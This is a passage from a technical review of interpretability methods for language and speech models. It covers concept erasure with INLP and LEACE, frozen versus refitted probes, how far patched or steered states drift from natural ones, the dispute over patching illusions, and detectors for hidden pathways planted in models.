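so the 30 steps of size 1 in their experiments amount to ordinary steering, with v as the vector and α = 30. They scored the edits with readers and the same formulas. On the Wikipedia sentences, in the final layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results were:

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 |
| AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 |
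| PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 |
| FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 |

HDMI scores almost as high on completeness as AlterRep, although it uses no labelled states to find its direction. An edit can therefore score highly without sharing training data or a method with the reader. The two may still share a direction, because in the final layer the states of singular and plural sentences have to differ along directions that the output layer uses. This overlap is harmless because it comes from the model.

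One variant of HDMI raises the score of "lock" without lowering that of "locks", so its direction also contains what the two forms share, such as the meaning of the verb. With this variant, completeness fell to 0.741, while selectivity hardly changed (0.815). The reader evidently responds more to the difference between the two forms than to a push towards a particular word. However, at α = 30, even a modest overlap between v and the reader's weights saturates the probability, so a completeness near 1 does not show how much an edit overshoots.

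Khorasani and colleagues also ran the comparison on CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tests built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. HDMI did well on most of them, but in one test of long-distance dependencies its selectivity was 0.465, compared with 1.000 for FGSM. Some of the perfect selectivities are probably uninformative. In CausalGym, the property that should stay unchanged is the type of the most recent preposition. Prompts such as "John walked because" contain no preposition, so the property has the same value for every item and the reader's answer is correct whatever the intervention does. On the gender test, all four methods have a selectivity of exactly 1.

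The researchers did not evaluate HDMI by the model's output, because HDMI works by changing the model's scores for the next word. An output measure would therefore be circular, and the reader is a more independent measure.

### Why removal scores so badly

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, and both delete the part of the state that these classifiers can read. Only AlterRep then adds a component on the other side of each classifier's boundary. Yet one method has a completeness of 1.000 and the other 0.331.

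Canby and colleagues attribute the gap to a distribution shift for the readers, whose training data include many states for plural subjects but none for a subject without number. They argue that the low scores come from this problem with the idea of removal, which would affect any method.

This explanation is plausible, but a completeness of 0.331 could also mean that the removal failed. At that score, the reader's probability is on average 0.335 away from 0.5, for example 0.835 for one of the two values, and the score is the same whichever value that is. The reader may still favor the correct number for each sentence, in which case number survived the edit, or it may favor the same number for every sentence, in which case it has nothing left to read. Projecting w out of the toy state in the first section had the second result, with a probability of 0.27 for every text. Canby and colleagues'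 formula gives this a completeness of 0.54, even though the projection removed everything that probe could read.

Canby and colleagues defend 0.5 as the goal. A probe trained on edited states could learn that 69.8% of the test subjects are singular and fall back on that figure, but a frozen reader can't learn this because it isn't trained on edited states. That is a good reason not to expect 0.698, but it doesn't justify expecting 0.5, because training on natural states doesn't constrain what a reader returns for a state that doesn't encode number.

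Comparing the readings for sentences that were singular before the edit with those for sentences that were plural easily separates the two possibilities. If the AUROC between the two groups is 0.5, the readings no longer distinguish them, even if the readings themselves are far from 0.5. INLP's completeness rose after the switch to linear readers, which cannot use nonlinear traces. This suggests that INLP leaves at least some information behind.

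### Refitting the reader

Even if a frozen reader can't tell the groups apart, the information may still be in the state. Suppose a model stores the number of the subject twice, so that its state is

h = (y, y),

where y is 1 for plural and −1 for singular. A reader with weights (1, 0) and no offset has the score y and is always right. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y). The frozen reader's score is now 0 for every sentence, its probability is 0.5, and the completeness of the removal is a perfect 1. But a reader trained afresh on the edited states will find the weights (0, 1) and again be right every time.

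The model behaves as before if its later layers use the second copy, but fails if they use the first, even though the information is still present in the second. If the frozen reader had used the second copy, its output would not have changed in either case.

This example comes from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, June 2026), which also tested whether real networks behave like it. Most of the experiments use small networks with four layers and 128-dimensional states, trained on three formal tasks. In Parity, the network reports whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. In S₃, it tracks the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible results. In Dyck-2, it tracks how deeply the current position is nested in two kinds of brackets. Jiang trained five types of network (a transformer, two versions of the Mamba architecture,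 and two older recurrent designs) four times on each task, for 60 runs in total.

In each run, Jiang fitted a probe to a layer, projected its direction out, and fitted a new probe to what remained. With one direction deleted, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 runs, and only one of the two exceptions was substantial. In the transformer on Dyck-2, accuracy was 1.000 before and after, and in Mamba on Parity it went from 0.987 to 0.988. For tasks with more than two possible answers, a probe has several weight vectors, and accuracy also recovered after all of them were deleted.

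Many studies delete a probe's direction and judge from the effect whether the model needs the information. Jiang's result undermines this test whether the effect is large or small. On Dyck-2, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy when one direction was deleted, even though the nesting depth was still perfectly readable. On Parity and S₃, the networks lost at most 4.9%, which makes it look as if they do not use what the probe reads.

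Jiang then used INLP to delete directions until no linear probe did better than chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions in separate runs of the model. The table shows the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that each deletion removed, for a selection of networks.

| Task and network | Directions deleted | Refitted accuracy afterwards (chance) | Cost | Cost of random deletion |
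|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.5) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.5) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (0.167) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

On Parity and S₃, nine of the ten networks lost between 0.78 and 0.98, while random deletions caused losses of at most 0.039. These networks depend on what the probe reads, although deleting one direction had suggested otherwise. The 100-direction results for Dyck-2 are hard to interpret because deleting most of a layer is destructive whichever directions are chosen. With only 32 directions deleted, the transformer lost 0.829, compared with 0.038 for a random set.

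Two results show how much a newly trained probe's accuracy can differ from the model's own. In the LSTM, one of the recurrent networks, a new probe still identified parity in 86% of cases after the deletion, but the network, whose weights had not changed, could no longer use that information and lost nearly all of its accuracy. In one run of Mamba on Parity, a new probe was at chance (0.514) after 23 deletions, but the network solved the task as well as before.

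This evidence comes mostly from formal tasks, where the right answer is exact and the network has little else to represent. Jiang also fine-tuned two small pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on Parity. Deleting 256 directions lowered their performance by 0.71 and 0.89 on average, compared with less than 0.03 for random directions, but the results varied widely between runs. Across the pretrained models, the deletion reached chance in only 4 of 16 cases. The numbers could be different for a concept such as sycophancy in a large model. In general, though, a concept may survive the deletion of one direction, and checking for this takes only one extra probe.

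The study also notes that some Mamba software stores a "residual" at each layer that leaves out that layer's own contribution. This vector differs from the true residual stream by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. A reader trained on one of these vectors and applied to the other would be wrong even on unedited states, and the program would give no warning.

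### What frozen and refitted readers measure

A frozen reader tests whether the altered state carries the concept in the form it has in ordinary text, while a refitted reader tests whether any probe of its type can recover the concept from the altered states. The frozen reader is usually the relevant test for steering, which aims to create a state that the model will treat like a natural one. The refitted reader matters more for a claim of removal, because a concept that one probe no longer detects may still be recoverable by another.

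Refitting a probe is less likely to be circular after a deletion than after steering, because a deletion's labels describe the original text. The researcher knows whether the original subject was plural, for example, regardless of whether the edit worked.

Canby and colleagues argue that a frozen reader is the right instrument for studying what an existing model uses, because the model is frozen too and its later layers can't learn to recover a concept from altered states. The LSTM result supports this argument, since the refitted probe greatly overstated what the network could still do. But the two-coordinate example shows that the later layers and the frozen reader may rely on different copies of a concept, so the reader can miss a concept that the model still uses. To support a claim that an edit removed a concept from a model, a researcher needs results from both the frozen and refitted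 readers, as well as the model's output.

### Why one direction is not enough, and when it is

Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021 to learn what information a model uses by deleting some of it. They used INLP to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT's states and measured how much worse BERT became at filling in blanks. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved that linear removal is complete, meaning no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, exactly when all classes have the same average state.

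This theorem explains why Jiang's probes recovered. Let Δ again be the difference between the two class averages. After a researcher projects a probe's weights w out of every state, the difference becomes

Δ − (w·Δ / ‖w‖²) w,

which is zero only if w and Δ point along the same line. The best directions for detection in Sadeghi and Becker's models had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δ. Deleting a direction with a cosine of c leaves √(1 − c²) of the difference, which is 89% to 97% for these values. A refitted probe has plenty left to work with.

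The theorem also implies that one deletion can be enough for a property with two values, provided that it makes the averages equal. Belrose and colleagues derive the edit that does this while changing the states as little as possible. Their method, LEACE, rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the part that is correlated with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. In the idealised case of two classes with the same spread, it reduces to

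h → h − (w·(h − μ) / w·Δ) Δ,

where μ is the average of all states and w = Σ⁻¹Δ is the best linear reader. Ordinary projection both measures and moves the state along w. LEACE measures along w but moves the state along Δ, the direction in which the classes differ.

Applying the frozen reader w to the result gives every text a score of w·μ + b, which is the reader's average score on unedited text. This also helps explain the low completeness of removal. Suppose the reader's typical scores are −4.5 without the concept and 4.5 with it, and 70% of the texts lack the concept. The average score is −1.8, so after the edit the reader gives every text a probability of 0.14. The completeness is only 0.28, even though no linear probe could now find the concept. Since a perfect linear removal can score slightly lower than the 0.331 INLP scored in BERT, INLP's score is not evidence that it failed.

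The number of directions that INLP deletes is also a poor estimate of how many a concept occupies. Parity has two values, so deleting one direction is enough to make the class averages equal, but Jiang's procedure deleted between 66 and 100 on average in the parity networks. The extra directions may carry other information, and deleting a random set of equal size is an imperfect control because random directions rarely contain much that the model uses. Deleting the extra directions could do much more damage in a language model than in the last layer of a network that only computes parity, which holds little other information.

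Belrose and colleagues showed the effect when they repeated the amnesic probing experiment. INLP deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove 18 parts of speech, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common class. LEACE deleted 17. Removal with INLP harmed BERT most at layer 6, while removal with LEACE had a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. A researcher who used only INLP would have located BERT's dependence on parts of speech in the wrong half of the network.

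The LEACE paper also removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of larger models. In LLaMA-7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method that ignores correlations within the state. Random deletions had no effect. Both methods guarantee linear removal, so the difference between them is most likely due to damage to other information, which a probe for part of speech alone would not detect.

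In that experiment, Belrose and colleagues worked through the model in order, computing each layer's edit from states that already included the earlier edits. This form of refitting was necessary because an edit computed from unaltered states may not remove the concept once earlier edits have changed those states.

### The limits of nonlinear removal

After LEACE, a nonlinear probe or the model itself may still recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can prevent this in general without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the state could contain the concept in encrypted form.

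*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) makes progress in less extreme cases. It trains a network to compress a state into a code that is statistically independent of the concept. A second network must reconstruct the original state from the code and the concept's value. If it succeeds, the code must have kept everything except the concept.

They tested the method on short biographies by removing gender and then training new classifiers on the codes. With BERT's states, the classifiers identified gender with about 56% accuracy, which is roughly chance for these data, and profession with about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, the best earlier method reached about 61% on profession, even though it had used profession labels during removal. With states from a LLaMA model, gender accuracy was still about 63%, so the removal was less thorough.

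The method is proven to remove a concept completely only if the reconstruction is perfect, the code is exactly independent of the concept, and the concept is independent of everything else in the text. The last condition fails for many biographies because some professions have far more women than others. In practice, the evidence that gender was removed is still that the classifiers the researchers tried could not detect it, and a different classifier might.

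The codes don't provide the missing example of a neutral state, either. They are not BERT states, so a frozen reader for BERT can't score them and BERT's later layers can't process them. Converting a code back into a BERT state requires a value for gender, and the resulting state encodes that value.

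## Experiments on how far intervened states depart from natural ones

A frozen reader learns only from the model's *natural distribution*, the range and pattern of activations the model produces on real inputs without intervention. Removing a concept can create a state with no natural counterpart, but many edits meant to produce a natural state also fail to do so.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a disc to show how patching can produce an unnatural state. Suppose that the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Patching the first coordinate of the state (r, 0) into the state (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, or about 41% further out than the furthest natural state. Each coordinate value occurs in some natural state, but the combination does not.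 Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes keeps every patched state inside the class.

A linear probe's score may not reveal that a state has departed from the natural ones. For example, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives the intervened state (r, r) the same score as the natural state (r, 0). Only a probe with weight on both coordinates can give a score outside the natural range.

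Grant and colleagues then measured three common interventions in language models. The first adds a difference of averages to the state. The second replaces the state with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The third patches along directions found by a version of distributed alignment search (DAS).

Grant and colleagues compared the intervened states with natural ones using the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to coincide with the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. This was true even of the autoencoder, whose reconstruction is supposed to leave the state's content unchanged. They stress that a departure from natural states does not invalidate a method, since the importance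 of the departure depends on how later layers process it.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A departure is *harmless* if later computation ignores it. The simplest case is a change v that the next weight matrix W maps to zero, so that

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

An MLP has many such directions because a matrix compresses its long vector of neuron values into the shorter residual stream. A departure is also harmless when a later step responds only to the sign of a value. Raising the value from 1 to 5 may take the state outside the natural distribution, but the output stays the same.

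Grant and colleagues point out that whether a divergence between intervened and natural states is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. A linear probe is not part of the model's later computation, so its weights may respond to a direction that every later layer ignores. A divergence that is harmless to the model can therefore still produce a false probe reading.

A departure is *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with four-entry states and three hidden units:

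- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network adds up the three units and answers "A" if the sum is positive. Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Class A's average minus class B's is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to either B state changes the answer to "A".

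The last column of the table adds a reader with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and an offset of −0.5, which separates the two classes perfectly.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B, first, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
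| B, second, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first edited state produces "A" through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. The second produces it through unit 1, as a natural A state does. The reader's score doesn't distinguish the two edited states, because both score exactly the same as a natural A state. Distance to the nearest natural state doesn't distinguish them either, since it is 0.87 for both.

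Grant and colleagues report that the effect disappears when they project the edited state back onto the region between the two A states, which they take as confirmation that the departure from natural states caused the effect. But the projection moves both edited states to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A, where the network's sum is zero. It therefore also removes the success that relied on the normal unit. The network doesn't necessarily process a point between natural states as it would a natural state.

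A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the first edited state produces "A" in some contexts, but in others it produces a third class, C, which no natural state would produce in those contexts. An edit that seems to work as intended on one set of prompts can therefore fail on another.

### The dispute over patching illusions

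Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a way for patching to find a hidden pathway. It combines a *disconnected* direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but normally does not vary. Patching along

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

measures the difference between two inputs along the first direction and writes part of it into the second.

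Their toy network copies a number x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, so normally only the third entry carries x to the output. Suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network therefore appears to store x along the patched direction, although the third entry is still 1.

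Linear probes with weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) all recover x perfectly from every natural state, so testing on natural states cannot show which of the three to prefer. On the patched state, they give 3, 1 and 2, and none of these values matches the output of 5.

Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions should exist in almost any MLP layer that lies between two parts of a model when one passes a feature to the other. In their main example, GPT-2 has to end a sentence with the right name. If the sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving something away, the right name is "Mary". They found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They consider the residual stream, where most steering and reading takes place, less prone to the problem.

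In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They agree that the geometry is common but regard it as a fact about distributed representations. They also object to the test for an illusion, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks how much of the effect remains.

In the toy network, they apply this test to (0, 0, 1), the direction that carries the signal. Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), whose last two components cancel when multiplied by the output weights of 2 and 1. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The genuine direction loses 80% of its effect, so the test would classify it as an illusion.

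Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP directions produced the intended answer in only 0.0% to 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 itself solves 91.6% of the task. They report rates of around 85% in their own work on another model and interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much patching changed the gap between the two names' scores, which can shift a lot without changing the answer. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

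The toy network shows that a patch can produce the right output for the wrong reason, but not how often this happens in practice. Measuring that requires a way to recognise such cases.

### Distance measures as a warning

Researchers can report each probe reading alongside the state's distance from natural states. They collect a reference set of natural states and compute the distance from it with one of several measures.

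The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from the intervened state ĥ to the closest state in the reference set. It assumes little about the shape of the natural distribution, but it weights all directions equally, even though natural states may vary by thousands along one direction and hardly at all along another.

The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by measuring each direction in units of its natural spread:

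D = √((ĥ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ĥ − μ)),

where μ is the average natural state and Σ is the covariance matrix. A step of length 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts as 100. A linear reader's score can never lie more standard deviations from its average than D. A small Mahalanobis distance therefore rules out an extreme score, although it doesn't guarantee a correct one. The measure treats the natural distribution as a single ellipsoid, so it can miss a gap in the middle, such as the empty centre of a ring.

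The *local principal-component distance* allows for curved shapes. It takes the nearest natural states, finds the directions along which they vary most, and measures the part of the edit that lies outside those directions:

D = ‖(I − P)(ĥ − x)‖,

where x is a nearby natural state and P projects onto the local directions. With 30 neighbours, there are at most 29 such directions in a space of perhaps 4,096, so nearly any disturbance counts as a departure.

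Some software already offers such warnings. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides tools for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One tool gives each patch a reliability score based on Mahalanobis distance. It classifies a distant state as harmless if the patch's effect is small and pernicious if the effect is large. This rule is questionable because a patch that works as intended also has a large effect.

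### Pathways planted in four models

Testing these measures requires cases where the researcher knows whether an intervention worked through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

The two tasks were subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys near the cabinet", and pronoun gender, such as choosing "he" after "The king from Paris said that". Each intervention edited the residual stream at the subject or the last token and counted as successful if the model gave the answer for the opposite number or gender.

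A planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b),

where x is the normalised input to a later MLP and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is exactly zero on all of them and the model's answers do not change. If an edit pushes the later state past b, the unit switches on and changes the scores of the two answers. Each configuration had 24 such units, half in directions where natural states vary widely and half in quiet ones.

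Each successful intervention was run again with the planted units switched off, to test whether it had relied on them. If the answer reverted, the intervention was a *wrong-mechanism success*.

The pathways came in four types. The first used new units that were inactive on all benchmark prompts, the second drove one existing neuron, and the third spread its influence over 64 neurons. All three can push individual neurons outside their normal range. The fourth, called *in-range*, spread its influence over 128 neurons but kept each within its normal range, so only their combination was unusual.

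The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones on the gender task. "Visible" covers the first three types of pathway. The last two columns are tests of later computation, explained below.

| Model | Pathways | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Visible | 0.35–0.40 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.82–0.86 |
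| GPT-2 small | In-range | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Visible | 0.35–0.38 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | In-range | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Visible | 0.35–0.44 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Pythia-6.9B | In-range | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Visible | 0.21–0.31 | 0.32–0.38 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | In-range | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

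On this task, nearest-neighbour and local principal-component distances scored below chance for every model and pathway, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46. An AUROC of 0.21 means that in 79% of pairs, the genuine success was further from the natural states than the wrong-mechanism success was. On the agreement task, neither measure had an AUROC above 0.62. Mahalanobis distance did better in some models and worse in others.

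Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. The low figures may therefore partly reflect how sensitive they made the pathways, and are no reason to distrust an edit for being close to natural states. Nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 when failed interventions were included and the question was whether the pathway supplied most of the decision. The distance contains some information about hidden pathways, but not among the successful interventions, which researchers usually want to interpret.

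### Testing what later layers do

Liu and Chen's alternative, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*, measures later computation instead of the edited state. They record the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the intervention and clamp every neuron to its recorded range, so that a value above the range drops to the top of it. If the model's preference for the answer shrinks, the answer depended on unusual activity. The measure is

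HPC = max(0, m − m′) / M,

where m is the model's margin for its answer over the alternative, m′ is the margin for the same answer after clamping, and M is the median margin in natural runs. If the margin falls from 3 to 0.5 and the natural median is 4, HPC is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. A change that later layers ignore has an HPC of zero.

The test can be run without knowledge of the planted units. For the visible pathways, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 across all four models and both tasks. But Liu and Chen regard this result as a sanity check, because they designed those pathways to cause the kind of activity that clamping detects.

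The in-range pathways are a harder test. On the three larger models, the AUROC of clamping fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. First projecting the later activity onto the pattern of its nearest natural neighbours raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases. On the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, it reached only 0.48, and no detector was reliably above chance.

The clamping test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can't detect a hidden pathway that runs through attention or another position. It may overestimate the dependence on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping itself.

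Liu and Chen also found that optimisation tends to find hidden pathways. On the gender task, when DAS learned its direction in a model with visible planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mostly on those pathways. A restricted version that could not use the 32 leading principal components or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways. An edit optimised to raise a reader's score could presumably exploit that reader's weaknesses in the same way.

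### A search in unmodified models

Planting pathways in a model tests what a detector can find, but not whether such pathways arise naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the unmodified models and counted the successes where clamping removed more than one typical natural margin. These cases made up at most 0.8% of successes for whole-state patches, differences of averages and ordinary DAS in every model and task.

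With one principal component excluded in Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of the 2,232 successes depended on out-of-range activity. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can extend over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task depended on such activity, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

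The search can miss illusions that use in-range pathways, which are made of normal-looking neuron values. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism using visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those using in-range ones. The results therefore suggest that illusions using visible pathways are rare for standard interventions on simple grammatical tasks in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Makelov and colleagues could still be right about in-range pathways, so the results do not settle the dispute.

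### What a distance implies for a reading

Liu and Chen classified interventions by the model's later computation and did not use a reader, so their AUROCs do not measure how well distance detects a false reading. An edit may put the concept into the state in its usual form, which makes the reading correct, but also trigger a hidden pathway. Another edit may work entirely through normal pathways and still produce a false reading, because the reader responds to a direction that the model ignores.

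When an intervened state is far from natural ones, the probe is extrapolating. Its accuracy on ordinary text is no longer good evidence for its reading, though the reading may still be correct. A small distance doesn't guarantee a correct reading either, because probes also make mistakes on natural states, and an average over thousands of entries can miss a small change along a direction that the probe weights heavily.

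None of these studies measures a probe's error rate on intervened states whose content is known. Grant and colleagues measured distances and model outputs, and Liu and Chen knew the truth about the pathway but not about the concept in the state. Canby and colleagues applied probes to edited states, but used them to decide what the states contained, so they had no separate truth to check the probes against. Patching in a whole state from another text gives a known answer, but that state is natural, so it doesn't test whether the probe extrapolates to unnatural ones. The true content of a steered or partly patched state is difficult to establish.

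Until someone does, a distance is most useful in comparison. A researcher can compare the intervened state's distance with the distances of held-out ordinary texts and of states altered by placebo vectors. The distance should be measured at the reader's layer, since a state can be close to natural ones at the edit and far from them later. The result also depends on the reference set. Liu and Chen estimated their natural ranges from the same kind of templated prompts that they edited, and more varied text could make the same state look more or less unusual.

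### Keeping edits close to natural states

Another approach is to choose edits that stay near the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the success rate. In a synthetic task, training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, larger distances correlated with worse performance on unfamiliar cases (R² = 0.73). Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

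Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers. On the gender task in GPT-2, this reduced the share of DAS successes that depended on visible planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, because the genuine direction was unavailable to the optimiser. Between 92% and 100% of its remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

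*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests interventions that follow the shape of the model's natural states. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the states for each answer. The averages for the days of the week lie on a loop, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them. They then replaced the model's state with points along this curve or along a straight line between two averages, and measured how far the resulting answer probabilities were from the model's natural ones.

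| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Following the curve was about 2.8 times better on average. It moved the model's answer through the days in order, while the straight path made the answer jump between non-adjacent days.

A linear reader has a related problem on the straight path. Between two averages with scores s₀ and s₁, its score at a fraction t of the way is

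s(t) = (1 − t)s₀ + ts₁.

Because a "Wednesday" probe is linear, its score along the straight line between the Monday and Friday averages is always highest at one of the two ends. The curved path passes through the Wednesday average, so the score can peak in the middle of that path.

This is good evidence that following natural states gives more natural outputs, but the study did not test whether it makes readings more accurate. The method also depends on knowing how a concept's values are arranged. Days and ages have an obvious order, but a researcher injecting sycophancy or "ocean" has no comparable set of intermediate values to fit a curve through.

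## Comparisons of the reader's score with the model's behaviour

After an edit, a researcher can record both the reader's score and the model's output. Either can change or stay the same, and each of the four combinations has more than one explanation.

| Reading | Behaviour | Simplest explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The edit added the concept and the model used it | The edit changed something else that affects both |
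| Changes | Stays the same | The state has the concept, but the model doesn't use it for this output | The reader responds to the edit itself, or the output measure is too coarse |
| Stays the same | Changes | The edit worked through something other than the concept | The reader missed the concept |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The edit failed | Later layers removed the edit, or neither measure is sensitive enough |

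### Large shifts in the reading, small changes in the output

Speech recognition systems make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others, and a probe can often identify a speaker's group from the system's internal states. This suggests that steering the states of a group with more errors towards those of a group with fewer could reduce the gap. Bourrel and colleagues tested this on Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large in September 2026.

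They built vectors from differences of averages or from a probe's weights. They added each vector at one layer, at every time step, to recordings from the group with more errors. Probes trained on unsteered recordings then classified the states at later layers. The output measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. After a broad search over settings, the researchers reran 22 of them with matched steered and unsteered transcripts. Four of the reruns gave these results:

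| System and groups | Recordings read as the target group | Change in word error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex | 5.52% → 99.87% | −0.237 |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 17.87% → 98.48% | −0.440 |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English speakers | 2.78% → 47.22% | −0.684 |
| Wav2Vec2, male to female | 8.09% → 99.87% | +0.118 |

In the first three rows both measures moved in the intended direction, but the size of one change was a poor guide to the size of the other. The smallest shift in the reading came with the largest drop in errors, although that result comes from only 36 recordings. Even this drop closed just 8% of the gap between Spanish and English speakers. Nine of the 22 reruns had a 95% interval for the change in errors that was entirely below zero, and none reduced errors by as much as 0.7 points. Because the researchers chose most of these settings for their promising results,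 the method probably helps less often than nine times out of 22.

In the Wav2Vec2 row, the probe classified nearly every male speaker as female, yet the transcripts got slightly worse. The probe was applied just after the edit, where the state still contains much of the added vector, so a large rise in the share classified as female is almost guaranteed. At the final layer, that share was 40.56%, compared with 39.67% without steering. A researcher who probed only the final layer would have concluded that neither measure moved. The combination of probe and transcript results therefore depends on which layer is probed, and a late layer is more relevant to the output.

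This result counts against the remedy, but it does not show that the probe was wrong. The probe measures whether a state resembles those of female speakers, while the word error rate measures whether the transcript is right. If the errors come from background noise or fast speech, which Bourrel and colleagues consider possible, a state could change from "male" to "female" without affecting the transcript.

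### Changes in behaviour that the reader misses

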